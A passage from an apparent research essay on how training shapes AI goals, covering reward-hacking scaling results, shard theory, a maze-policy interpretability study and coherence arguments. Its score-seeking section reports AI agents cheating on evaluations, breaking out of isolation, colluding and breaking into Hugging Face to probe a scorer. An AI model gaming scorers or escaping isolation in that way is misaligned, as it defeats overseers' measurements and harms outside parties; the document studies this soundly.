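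In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and kept the policy fixed. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds log M, moving the policy further brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. This suggests that collecting more comparisons of the same kind is a slow way to make an imperfect reward safe for a stronger optimiser.

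Size did matter in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), which measured how often language models exploit flaws in an evaluator. Its measure of visible hacking was 0.48 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.65 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Visible hacking appeared only in models that could also predict, when asked directly, what the evaluator would accept. This fits the warning from Gao and colleagues, since a model that cannot predict the evaluator cannot deliberately exploit it. Instruction-tuned models made these predictions better than their base versions, but safety training could partly suppress the hacking.

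### Score-seeking in 2026

Score-seeking has since become common enough to interfere with measurements of what models can do. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies the task disallows.

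The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR does not regard any of these figures as robust. Even the lowest has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder, OpenAI initially said the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test. But METR concluded in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that decided whether the agents had passed. About 1,200 agents that were supposed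 to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Neither case tests the effect of size. A high rate of cheating in one model could come from its training, its skill or its number of parameters, and METR did not compare otherwise identical models of different sizes. But a small or weak model could not have done most of this cheating, so the cases fit the prediction that more capable models find more ways to exploit a flawed score.

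It is less clear whether these models were using heuristics or pursuing a goal. A model trained on thousands of automatically scored tasks might have learned many separate tricks for passing tests, each triggered by familiar cues. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often models cheat, as we would expect if they had learned such tricks. But wording could also change how often a model pursuing a goal cheats, if it changes what the model predicts the scorer will accept.

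The Hugging Face incident is harder to explain with fixed tricks. The agents believed that the scorer would check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way, and they worked extensively to get around that check. METR reports that this belief was wrong, so the agents were responding to their own model of the scorer and not just to cues that had led to reward before. This is evidence that they were planning towards an outcome, a passing score.

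However, the agents probably did not learn simply to maximise their own scores. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. They might have wanted the whole group to pass, or learned to cooperate from human text or earlier training. Others may have had little to lose, since many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks.

"Get the scorer to mark this as a pass" is a very general objective. It takes few words to describe, applies to every task with a scorer, and calls for different actions in each. It is still a proxy, because the designers wanted the agents to solve the tasks. Larger models could therefore acquire more general goals, as hoped, without acquiring the intended ones.

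To count as a compact goal, score-seeking would also have to govern what the models do when nothing is scoring them. Both cases come from evaluations, so they don't show whether it does, even if learning to cheat can affect behaviour elsewhere. One test would be to give a model work with no apparent scorer and check whether it does what the user asked. But good work would be only weak evidence against a general goal, because a model that wants a high score might behave well because it suspects a hidden scorer. METR wants AI companies to investigate what "motives" lie behind serious incidents and how training produced them, which would require access to the training as well as the model's behaviour.

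## Shard theory and values that depend on context

Shard theory is a proposed explanation of how training produces an agent's motives. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two alignment researchers, set it out in a September 2022 essay on human values, and they apply much the same account to artificial agents. A shard is an influence on an agent's decisions. Past reinforcement creates it, and certain contexts activate it. According to the theory, reinforcement learning usually gives an agent many shards that are active in different situations, rather than a single goal.

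The experiments described so far mostly tested whether an agent learns the intended goal or the proxy. Shard theorists would expect it to learn both to some extent. In the red-door maze, an agent that reaches a door may have been steering towards both red things and door-shaped things, so the reward strengthens both tendencies. If the agent later enters a maze with a blue door and a red vase, its choice should depend on which tendency the situation activates more strongly. It might go to the vase, for example, if the vase is closer.

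### How a reward becomes a value

*The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, uses friendship as its example. A person tells a joke, a friend smiles, and the smile triggers a reward in the person's brain. Through a process called credit assignment, the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell the joke. The effect carries over to similar thoughts, so the next time the friend is nearby, the person feels some pull towards spending time together.

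A value of helping friends could develop in the same way. Suppose someone carries a friend's boxes upstairs and gets a grateful smile. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) suggests that the brain might assign credit by a crude rule, strengthening every computation from the last 30 seconds that wasn't already running before then. This rule would strengthen noticing the friend's struggle and offering to help. It would also strengthen humming, if the person had just started to hum. But humming seldom leads to a reward again, so it survives as a tic at most, while noticing and offering keep bringing rewards.

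Shards grow when one strengthened computation sets up another. In Udell's example, a baby's crying brings a lollipop within reach, the baby reaches for it, and the sugar then strengthens both the crying and the reaching. Someone who phones a friend to ask how the move is going may likewise end up helping, so phoning becomes part of the same shard as helping. Pope and Turner expect most shards to attach to concepts in the agent's model of the world, such as the friend being better off, rather than to the reward itself. That would explain why people sometimes help friends who never find out. Pope made a similar point about language models on AXRP in 2023. Training selected GPT-4 for accurate text prediction, but he doesn't think that is its goal.

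Several shards can be active at once, and proponents describe them as bidding for different plans. The theory doesn't specify how bids combine, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a deadline always adds 1 point to working, and the friendship shard adds 2 points to helping, but only when the friend is in the room. Under the formula that fitted the choices of Brown and Young's maze agents, an option with a 1-point lead has a 73% chance of being chosen. The person therefore helps 73% of the time when the friend is present and 27% of the time when the friend is absent, even if the friend needs the help just as badly in both cases.

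Larger shards can also influence which shards grow in future. Udell describes someone who turns down an offer from a top-ranked law school because going there would feed an egoistic streak they dislike. Their other shards steer the decision before the egoistic one gets stronger. People avoid heroin for a similar reason, even though it would trigger a lot of reward.

Udell thinks the usual model of an agent with a fixed utility function (a ranking of possible worlds by how good they are) makes it mysterious that anyone would turn down the law school for this reason. That seems too strong, because an agent with one fixed goal also has a reason to avoid experiences that would change its goal. The heroin example is better evidence, but only against the view that people seek reward for its own sake.

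### Context dependence without a shortage of capacity

One passage by Udell makes shard theory sound like another version of the capacity argument. He describes shards as "what utility functions look like for bounded trained agents". A complete ranking of possible worlds is far too big for a brain to store, so the brain keeps a compressed version in which each shard covers one term. If that were the whole explanation, an agent with enough room could store the full ranking and do without shards. Another proponent of shard theory objected to the passage, though not over this implication. In his view, it assumes too much to say that an agent ranks possible worlds at all.

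The mechanism doesn't require limited capacity. Reinforcement strengthens the computations that were active before a reward, and those computations were active in particular situations, regardless of the network's size. A shard should lose influence if it repeatedly leads to worse results or if the agent stops entering the situations that activate it, and a larger network doesn't by itself cause either. Shard theory therefore doesn't predict that contextual values disappear in larger models.

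Shard theory makes some predictions about scale. Udell expects simple agents to pick up every proxy they can represent that brings in a little extra reward. A shard can respond only to things the network represents, so a larger network, which can represent more, could acquire more proxies. This is roughly the opposite of what the capacity argument predicts.

Shards should also become more sophisticated. A simple shard is little more than a reflex, like reaching for a red disc. An undated wiki entry, also titled *Shard Theory*, says that large networks can contain "quite intelligent constituent shards" that negotiate with one another. Udell expects such shards to respond to a wider range of situations and to draw on richer models of the world. He compares moral philosophy to such a negotiation, in which shards agree on a rule that suits each of them in the situations it covers. Nothing determines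 what the rule requires outside those situations, so an agent's considered principles are underdetermined too. This leaves open whether bargaining would eventually merge the shards into one goal.

Some shard theorists go further and claim that a network's architecture hardly affects its values. They expect two large networks of different types to acquire similar values if they receive the same experiences in the same order. One critic doubts this because of results on modular addition, the clock-like sums described earlier. A small transformer solved them with three to five frequencies of rotation, while a simpler type of network with about as many parameters used up to 50. This shows that architecture can change how a network solves a task, but it doesn't show that architecture changes a network's values.

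The same critic expects broader training to weaken contextual values. The more kinds of task an agent trains on, the fewer proxies correlate with reward in all of them, so training should increasingly favour agents that aim at the reward directly. If he is right, the variety of tasks weakens the proxies, and a larger network trained on the same few tasks would keep them.

### A mouse that goes to the cheese or the corner

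In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a project Turner supervised, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for several goals inside one network. The network has 3.5 million parameters and is one of those that Langosco and colleagues trained to guide a mouse through a maze to cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner.

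The mouse couldn't earn the reward just by going to the corner, because it still had to find the cheese within the block. It could succeed every time either by heading for the cheese from the start or by heading for the corner and then for any cheese nearby. Success in the training mazes was therefore consistent with both the intended goal and a combination of two simpler tendencies.

Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 such networks, with cheese regions ranging from a single square to 15 by 15. The two trained with the smallest regions did not pursue cheese outside the top right block. A separate attraction to cheese would have been of little use during their training, since going to the corner already brought the mouse to the cheese or right next to it.

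Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere and recorded the network's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model raised this to 82.4% using only three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
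- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese.

The longer each distance was, the less likely the mouse was to go to the cheese. The distance to the corner contributed most, and without it accuracy fell to 75.9%. This distance measures how far the cheese is from where it was in training, so the result fits the idea that a shard is most active in situations like those that reinforced it.

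The effect of the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese is odder. The mouse can't walk through walls, so if its only goal were to reach the cheese quickly, only the number of steps should matter. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese close by activates the mouse's pursuit of it. But they are less confident that this distance affects the mouse's decisions than they are about the number of steps, and leaving the distance out lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%.

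A single goal could also explain these statistics. A formula that assigned value to both the cheese and the corner, and subtracted for distance, would send the mouse to different places in different mazes.

### Editing the mouse's destination

Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network, which represents each image of the maze as 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. They inspected the grids and found 11 in which high values follow the cheese around the maze.

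To check whether the network uses these grids, they replaced the grids' contents in 200 mazes with values recorded in other mazes, and compared the network's preferred move at the fork before and after. The preferred move changed in 40% of the mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The grids therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not entirely, through the information they carry about the cheese's position.

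When Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one of the grids to a high value, the mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the mouse's usual route to the corner.

They measured this with the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the shortest path to each square. In 13 by 13 mazes, this measure averaged 0.647 when they edited one activation and 0.695 when they edited one activation in each of the 11 grids. These are averages per move, so the chance of following a whole path is much lower. Putting real cheese on the square worked even better, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they did not find.

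Another method edits all the grids together. Mini and colleagues recorded the activations for a maze with and without cheese, and subtracted the difference as the mouse moved. The mouse then usually behaved as if there were no cheese. They also computed a similar difference for the top right corner, and adding it made the mouse more likely to go there. Both edits still worked when made at once. But adding the cheese difference did not make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese, and subtracting the corner difference did not make it less likely to go to the corner.

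The cheese edits alone show how the network locates cheese, but not how many goals it has, because a mouse that cared only about cheese would also follow a false signal. Better evidence for two goals is that Mini and colleagues could change the pull of the cheese and the pull of the corner separately. The mouse also sometimes headed for the corner even when they had planted a strong cheese signal elsewhere, so a failure to see the cheese probably doesn't explain all of its trips to the corner.

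### Was the network too weak?

When Turner discussed these results online, a commenter suggested that the network might be too weak to be informative, and that a stronger agent might learn an explicit route-finding method and simply go to the cheese.

Turner replied that the network was strong enough for its task, since it reached the cheese in nearly every training maze. He said Langosco and colleagues had also trained a version with a quarter as many channels (grids) in each layer, which also learned to reach the cheese every time. The number of parameters in a layer of this kind depends on the number of input channels multiplied by the number of output channels, so the smaller network probably had about a sixteenth as many parameters in most layers. By that standard, the network that Mini and colleagues studied had plenty of spare capacity.

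This is good evidence against the claim that the network was too small for its training mazes, but it doesn't show whether size affects the choice between cheese and corner. Testing that would require comparing the smaller and larger networks in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, and Turner reported only the training result for the smaller network.

He also mentioned that even the network trained with the largest cheese region, 15 by 15 squares, sometimes went to the corner. The mazes vary in size, and a region that large covers the whole of many of them, so the cheese must often have been away from the corner during training. The network was still somewhat attracted to the corner. This fits shard theory fairly well, although in the biggest mazes the cheese was still always towards the top right.

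Turner said in his reply that he thought this type of network could hardly learn explicit search, because search is awkward to represent in it. If so, the experiment is less useful as a test of shard theory, because the choice of network had more or less ruled out one of the main alternatives, an agent that plans its route to a single fixed goal.

The commenter proposed repeating the experiment with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and uses it to train its policy. He was willing to bet at even odds that a medium or large version would find the cheese in over 90% of test mazes, and he gave about a one in five chance that it would do so in over 99%. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by more than 90% and very surprised by more than 99%. Neither reported any results. A high score would be hard to attribute to capacity because DreamerV3 also learns differently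 from the original agent.

Turner added that the outcome would not matter much for shard theory as applied to language models, which he thinks improve mainly through more data and parameters. He may be right, but then a poor result in mazes would be only weak evidence against the theory.

### Could any behaviour count against it?

Critics have asked whether shard theory rules anything out. One pointed out that almost any policy can be divided into fragments, including the policy of an agent that maximises a single utility function. If shard theory claimed only that policies have parts, it would therefore rule out almost nothing. For example, the invented numbers about the friend and the deadline could fit either two shards or one utility function that gives weight to helping friends who are in the room.

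The critic acknowledged that the theory also claims that different shards care about different things, such as juice or candy, which was the part he found hard to reconcile with his own experience. He noted that shard theorists had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding shards in a network. Another critic asked whether a shard is a policy, a utility function restricted to certain contexts, or something else.

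A proponent answered that the theory does constrain what we should expect, because a shard should be active in situations that resemble those in which it was reinforced. In psychology experiments, people obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. The proponent's explanation is that earlier encounters with authority had strengthened their tendency to defer. If people had instead become especially obedient around small dogs, shard theory would have trouble explaining it. This is a real prediction, but not a very risky one, since most theories of learning would make it too.

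Udell's team described a more demanding test for artificial agents. Researchers would take an agent out of its training environment and offer it several proxies for its old reward, placed so that pursuing one means a detour from another. An agent that makes detours for several proxies must value each to some extent, while one that makes detours only for coins has learned a single goal. The researchers would then vary the training to find out which proxies the agent comes to value. The preferences of Brown and Young's maze agents followed largely from the goals they had trained on, which fits the claim that training history shapes values.

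*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) tried to find and replace the goal inside another small agent, so that whatever reasoning served the old goal would serve the new one. This preliminary study found no such reasoning, but it did find reflexes tied to particular goals and could partly redirect them. *Searching for Goals*, a second write-up of the same study, concludes more strongly that the agent has no redirectable long-range reasoning towards goals. The reflexes resemble the simplest kind of shard, but they would also fit any theory in which small agents rely on heuristics. The study doesn't test what shard theory predicts about larger agents.

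The theory's account of human values is easier to challenge. It assumes that genes fix the brain's reward system and learning rules but specify few values directly. Critics object that many values and attitudes are heritable. A defender replied that genes could affect values indirectly, through how people learn. The defender's example was mathematical ability, which also appears to be heritable, although evolution is unlikely to have written mathematics into the genome. Udell admits that the theory doesn't explain why people get better at learning from their mistakes as they age. A fixed, crude rule for credit assignment shouldn't improve over time.

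One critic argued that shard theorists focus so much on attacking the picture of a rational maximiser that they neglect how rational agents could emerge from shards. The critic also thought the theory mostly repackaged what many machine learning researchers already assume, that networks are collections of heuristics. Turner disagreed, because he takes the usual assumption to mean a set of shallow statistical rules, whereas he sees shards as interlocking and gradually building up intelligence. He said he had written about the emergence of rational agents once in some detail, but had stopped developing the theory before getting past its basics.

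Turner distinguishes choosing actions by predicting their consequences from maximising one fixed objective in every situation, and an agent can do the first without the second. The person in Udell's law school example decides by predicting the consequences of going, but might act on other values on another day. Turner thinks shard agents can be highly "consequentialist" in the first sense.

A model that plans ahead could therefore still be made of shards. The agents that broke into Hugging Face planned towards a passing score, but they might do so only in situations that resemble scored tests. Researchers could distinguish the two views by offering a model the same outcomes in different contexts. A model with a fixed objective would rank them the same way each time, but a model made of shards might not. Turner believes that shards predict the behaviour of GPT-4 and of people better than a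 single fixed objective does, and he offered to bet on it.

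## The argument that capable agents converge on compact goals

Turner's offer to bet concerned GPT-4 and people, and shards could describe both well without describing more capable agents. Several alignment researchers expect such agents to converge on a compact goal, meaning a single objective that can be described briefly and governs their choices in every context. Their three reasons are that an agent with conflicting preferences can lose things it values, that learning may replace narrow values with simpler and broader ones, and that an agent in an unfamiliar situation may have to work out what its old habits were for. These reasons rest on different premises and lead to different predictions about larger models.

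### Trading in circles

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money to swap anything for something it prefers. It starts with A and 100 units. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and the agent pays each time. After one round it has A again but only 97 units, and after 33 rounds it has A and 1 unit. Philosophers call this a money pump. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives a version with apples, pears and quinces.

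According to this argument, an agent avoids all such predictable losses only if it acts as though it maximised expected utility. That means giving every outcome a number, its utility, and choosing the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. The argument is usually supported by a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that such utilities exist whenever an agent's preferences satisfy a few axioms. The circular preferences above violate one of these axioms, transitivity.

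Rohin Shah treats the theorem as a way to describe choices briefly. A full list of an agent's choices between pairs of 100 outcomes has 4,950 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the 100 outcomes is enough. If they also satisfy the other axioms, 100 numbers, one for each outcome, are enough to describe the agent's choices between all possible gambles on those outcomes as well.

However, the 100 numbers can be anything. An agent choosing among a million outcomes could need a million unrelated numbers and still be coherent, meaning that its choices fit one stable ranking. So even if we accept all the theorem's axioms, it doesn't show that a coherent agent's goal is compact.

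Shah's main objection is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a function could assign 1 to whatever action the agent would take after everything that has happened so far, and 0 to any other action. The agent then gets the highest possible score at every step, even if it is a robot that only twitches. The same argument applies to the circular trader. If it values whole histories and not just what it ends up holding, it may have wanted exactly that series of trades, in which case it lost nothing it cared about.

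One critic replied that training would eliminate such odd preferences, because reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes penalises an agent for running around in circles. Another commenter pointed out that this reply adds a missing premise, that the agent cares about outcomes. Money pumps matter to such an agent, but the theorem doesn't show that agents will be like this. People do train models in ways that make outcomes matter, for example by rewarding answers that a program can check. Shah has said that deep reinforcement learning is likely, though not certain, to produce strongly goal-directed systems. He objects only to deriving this from the theorem.

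Training also removes circular preferences only if they lower the training score. An agent that kept walking between three doors would run out of time and lose reward. But if three options never occur together in training, or all earn the same reward, circular preferences among them don't lower the score. This is another case of underdetermination, in which the agent's preferences among those options are a by-product of whatever else it learned.

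Preferences that arise as by-products of training can also be fairly coherent. The preferences of Brown and Young's maze agents were mostly consistent with each object having a single score, although some of the agents had never had to choose between two objects in training. Nobody had exploited those agents, so the threat of exploitation can't explain their coherence.

An agent might instead correct its own preferences after training. AI Impacts lists four conditions for this. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make fixing it worthwhile, and the agent must be able to change its own preferences. It must also respond by becoming coherent, rather than concluding that losing the money was fine because it liked every swap. The pressure towards coherence could therefore exist but be too weak to matter.

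Katja Grace, the page's main author, nevertheless thinks that Shah concedes too little. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she argues that the pressure does push agents towards goals. AI Impacts quotes her example of a creature with no settled view on whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen. If the creature becomes more coherent, it will probably settle on a value of about twelve. It is unlikely to start wanting to ride a dolphin, or to twitch. This seems right, but it implies only that the agent will become less conflicted about what it already wanted. An agent that wavers between a proxy and the intended goal could settle on a fixed trade-off between them.

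An agent can also avoid losses without a complete ranking. Suppose it can't rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome, and adding €1 to either doesn't change that. It might trade Paris plus €1 for Rome, and later trade Rome for Paris, leaving it €1 poorer. It can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down.

Defenders of coherence reply that real agents don't know which offers they will get. Suppose this agent has turned down Paris plus €1 at one time and Rome plus €1 at another. If it must now choose between the two jobs without the extra euro, it has to break its rule. These defenders think it is simpler to have consistent preferences. But the rule works better the further ahead an agent can plan, so a more capable agent could have less need for a complete ranking.

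Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, makes a version of the argument that does not involve a hostile trader. A complicated task takes many actions, perhaps in several domains and over a long time, and all of them have to serve the same end, so whatever carries out the task must be coherent while doing so. A sceptic of coherence arguments found this more plausible but noted that it applies to the process that carries out the task, not necessarily to the trained network. A model could persistently pursue one aim for a week and then, given different instructions, pursue another just as persistently.

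### Narrow values as cases of broader ones

In *Value systematization* (2023), Richard Ngo proposes a different route to broad goals. He defines value systematisation as an agent learning to represent its existing values as examples or special cases of simpler values with a wider scope. He compares this to how Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity.

Suppose someone values honesty, kindness and keeping promises, each for its own sake. When a friend asks her a question whose honest answer would be cruel, she can't decide what to do from these values alone. On reflection, she notices that all three usually make people's lives go better, and she comes to value human welfare itself, with the three as ways to promote it. She can now decide how to answer her friend, and what to do in many other cases where her old values conflicted or didn't apply. But she no longer values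 honesty for its own sake. In a similar example of Ngo's, the person ends up lying whenever it is useful.

Systematisation trades simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, the preservation of existing values. Suppose an agent has 20 narrow values that take 30 bits each to describe, or 600 bits in total. A broad value that covers nearly all of them takes 100 bits, but the agent needs a 20-bit exception for each case where it keeps its old verdict instead. With 10 exceptions, the total is 300 bits, half the original length. With 25, it is 600 bits, no shorter than the original. Utilitarians, who care mainly about maximising welfare, accept many verdicts that other people find wrong, so they need few exceptions.

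What would drive this in a network? Ngo suggests several possibilities:

- Training has a simplicity bias, which may favour simpler values.
- If developers reward a model for accurately describing its intentions before it acts, it may come to favour intentions that are quick to explain and justify.
- A model might reason about how to trade its values off in a new situation, and training might then build its conclusions into its parameters.

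He calls the idea "grokking values". A network groks when it starts to generalise long after it has fit its training data, as the network that learned addition modulo 113 did. The comparison is limited because the general rule for addition agreed with every training example, whereas caring about welfare can call for a different action from valuing honesty. If training rewards honest answers even when a lie would make people happier, a model that acts on the broad value earns less reward, and the value's simplicity may not be enough to favour it. Systematisation should be easiest where the broad value and the narrow ones fit the training data equally well.

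The simplicity bias can also make values narrower, which Ngo calls value concretisation. Suppose a model values acquiring resources and is then trained further in environments where money is the only resource. Valuing only money would earn as much reward as valuing resources in general, and if it is simpler to represent, the broader value may disappear.

Most of the evidence for systematisation comes from people, and it is uneven. Ngo notes that people seldom feel an urge to systematise their taste in food. A comment on his essay, *Morality seems like the domain where humans have the strongest instinct*, suggests that even in morality the urge may be a cultural habit. It quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who asked people about acts that were disgusting but harmed nobody. Students at the University of Pennsylvania readily explained their judgments, and 73% of them tolerated the act in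 a story involving a dead chicken. They were the only one of twelve groups in which a majority did. Working-class adults a few blocks away often stared at him in disbelief when he asked why the act was wrong.

A language model could learn the habit of systematising from the same culture's books and essays, but the cause would then be its training data, not a general tendency of capable minds.

A later comment in the same discussion points out that an agent can resolve a conflict between two rules by adding a special case, such as "in this situation, rule X wins over rule Y". Chess players improve partly by adding exceptions to their principles. Another commenter objected that chess has a single overriding aim, to win, and that good players treat all their principles as means to it. That is true of chess, but applying it to agents in general assumes that their values serve one aim, which is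 the point in dispute.

Ruthenis raised the more basic objection that an agent valuing X, Y and Z for their own sake has no obvious reason to rewrite itself to value W, even if W is a simple rule that generates all three. It could use W as a quick guide and occasionally check its plans against X, Y and Z. Ngo replied that narrow values are often too vague to check plans against. For example, a commitment not to lie doesn't settle what counts as a lie. He thinks a highly capable mind would probably notice that its values didn't make sense and correct them.

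Another commenter asked why vague values need correcting at all, since people often follow whichever value feels stronger at the time. Ruthenis likewise pointed out that people with conflicting rules still act in the end. Ngo's reply explains why an agent might want clearer values, but it doesn't show that they have to be fewer or broader.

### Working out what the heuristics were for

Ruthenis had earlier given his own account of how an agent comes to have a single goal, in *Value Formation*. He starts with an agent that has many heuristics and does much better than chance in training, say by getting half the possible reward. Its environment is too varied for fixed heuristics to improve much on that. Training therefore gives the agent a general planner, which takes a model of the world and a desired state of some part of it, and finds actions that would bring that state about.

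Ruthenis gives two reasons why training wouldn't aim the planner straight at the reward. The agent may have no concept of what determines the reward, just as people in the Stone Age had no concept of genes. The heuristics also contain knowledge that the planner can't access, and bypassing them would waste it. Since training makes only small improvements, each of which has to help immediately, it starts by having the heuristics direct the planner.

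The planner then infers what each heuristic was for, either by observing when it becomes active and what happens next, or by imagining situations and checking which heuristics respond. In an online discussion, Ruthenis gave the example of someone who recoils from spiders and agrees to sleep in a haunted house to win a bet. His plan contains no spiders, so the reflex stays inactive until there is one on his nose. If he had known that he wanted to avoid spiders, he could have asked in advance whether the house was likely to have any.

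In the last step, which Ruthenis calls value compilation, the agent combines the goals it has inferred. If two goals together usually keep some third thing steady, the agent concludes that the third thing was the purpose of both, and pursues it instead of the original goals. In one of his examples, a vain man who grew up with expensive cars and silk pillows comes to realise that he values status, and is then happy to exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne.

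Ruthenis argues that a short list of broad goals is better than a long list of narrow ones because the agent no longer works against itself, decides faster, and can act sensibly in situations where the familiar cues are missing. He doesn't claim that all goals must merge into one. For example, a taste in fruit and an opinion about commas may share no purpose for the planner to find, so they would stay separate.

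The weakest premise is that the agent drops its old goals once it has found a broader one. Ruthenis later moved away from it, saying in his exchange with Ngo that the original story still seemed plausible but unnecessary. He argued that a mind that plans on a large scale will translate its concern for Alice and Bob into a concern for people in general, or for the economy, because that makes planning easier. An ideal agent would remember that it was doing this for Alice and Bob, but people tend to forget, and he thinks this is how they drift towards broad values. If he is right, reflection alone gives an agent broad plans, and its ultimate values become broad only if it forgets its original reasons.

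Another proponent of shard theory disputed that the planner is separate from the shards. He argued that planning happens when shards respond to imagined situations as they do to real ones. If a person planning to enter a haunted house thinks of spiders there, the shard that makes him recoil from real spiders makes the plan unattractive. He also doubted that many people, even philosophically minded ones, give up their early values, like "don't kill" and "be a good friend", when they become reflective adults. Ruthenis replied that most people don't take their philosophy very seriously, but that he expects superintelligent systems to do so.

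### A yardstick or a target

Turner agrees that agents made of shards have a reason to become more coherent. He gives the example of an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. Its dog shard makes it daydream about dogs at work, so it gets fewer diamonds and less time with dogs. By the standards of both shards, it would be better to stop. Given enough time and the ability to modify itself, the agent should settle on a way of making decisions that avoids such losses. Turner thinks a wide range of shard-based minds would become expected-utility optimisers in this way, though he calls this a "somewhat mild statement".

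He considers it mild because he sees the utility function differently, as a tool the agent makes to govern its own trade-offs. Suppose an hour with a dog is worth two diamonds to the agent. It can use that rate to choose between an afternoon at a kennel and an afternoon at a diamond mine, without searching every possible future for the one with the highest total. Such a search might find a plan to fill the universe with tiny objects that barely qualify as dogs or diamonds. The shards would reject any utility function that they could foresee leading to that outcome, because it would satisfy neither of them.

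An agent can therefore be coherent without being a global maximiser, because it can choose consistently among the plans it considers without looking for the most extreme plan available. Turner also thinks an agent would mostly try to be coherent in situations it expects to meet, since working out a policy for bizarre ones would waste computation. Commenting on *Value Formation*, he doubted that heuristics would lose control to a planner, and he suspected that general planning arises through heuristics controlling planning machinery. On that view, the shards would use a goal inferred by the planner as one more tool.

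Wei Dai, whose question had prompted Turner's remarks, still worried that shards might choose a bad utility function, since individual shards needn't be very clever, and that competition might force an AI to become more of an optimiser before it was ready. Turner's safeguard covers only consequences that the shards can foresee, and they may be unable to foresee the worst consequences of a bad choice.

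### Compression or reflection

The arguments reach different conclusions about capacity because they rely on different causes. If agents acquire broad values to save space, a larger model has less need to do so. Ngo agrees, and expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative about their values than people are, because human brains are under much tighter limits on size and data than artificial networks. In the invented example, a broad value with 10 exceptions saved 300 bits, which is negligible for a model that can store billions. Experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues also support this conclusion, since the penalty on complexity was weaker in wider networks.

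A model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress, but the simplicity bias may remain, so compression could continue at any size. However, larger size alone is no reason to expect more compression.

If reflection is the cause, the prediction reverses, and more capable agents should converge faster and further. In *Value Formation*, the planner does the compiling while the agent runs, without help from training. A better model of the world should make it easier to find purposes that several heuristics share, and more computation gives the agent more time to look for them. More capable agents should also detect circular preferences more easily, which is the first condition on Grace's list.

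AI companies usually increase parameters and computation together, so comparing small and large commercial models can't show whether compression or reflection drives convergence. Researchers could test this with mixture-of-experts models, which add mainly parameters, and looped models, which add only computation. Adding parameters should weaken convergence if compression drives it, while adding loops or letting the same model reason for longer should strengthen convergence if reflection drives it. The test would need to keep the training data fixed and use choices that a model with one broad value would make differently from a model with a set of narrow ones.

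More reflection might also protect narrow values. An agent that values honesty has a reason not to switch to caring only about welfare if it can predict that the switch would lead it to lie. Whether reflection leads to a compact goal therefore depends partly on how much the agent already cares about simplicity.

### Which goal they would converge on

These arguments give no reason to expect agents to converge on the intended goal in particular. Money-pump arguments don't limit what an agent ranks highest, so an agent that always prefers red vases to blue doors is as safe from exploitation as one with the opposite preference.

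Systematisation can produce desirable or undesirable broad values, as Ngo's examples show. A model that values obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted in some idealised setting. One that values obedience and appearing trustworthy might come to value high reward, and one that values curiosity and gaining access to tools might come to value power over the world. Training could easily instil all of these narrow values in the same model, and the broad value would then depend on which of them it combined. Ngo doubts that values would become absurdly simple, like a desire to fill the universe with some tiny molecular shape. Earlier versions of the agent would find such a goal alien, and goals like human flourishing may also be fairly simple for an agent that already has the concepts.

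Ruthenis states that compilation ends in misalignment, because the compiled goal summarizes heuristics that were only proxies for the reward. In the red-door example, an agent that learned to turn towards red rectangles enters a maze with a blue door and a red vase, and tries to infer what its habit was for. "Reaching doors" and "reaching red things" both explain the habit, because doors and red things always coincided in the mazes where it formed. The agent can't resolve this ambiguity by thinking harder about the habit, since its training data fits both goals.

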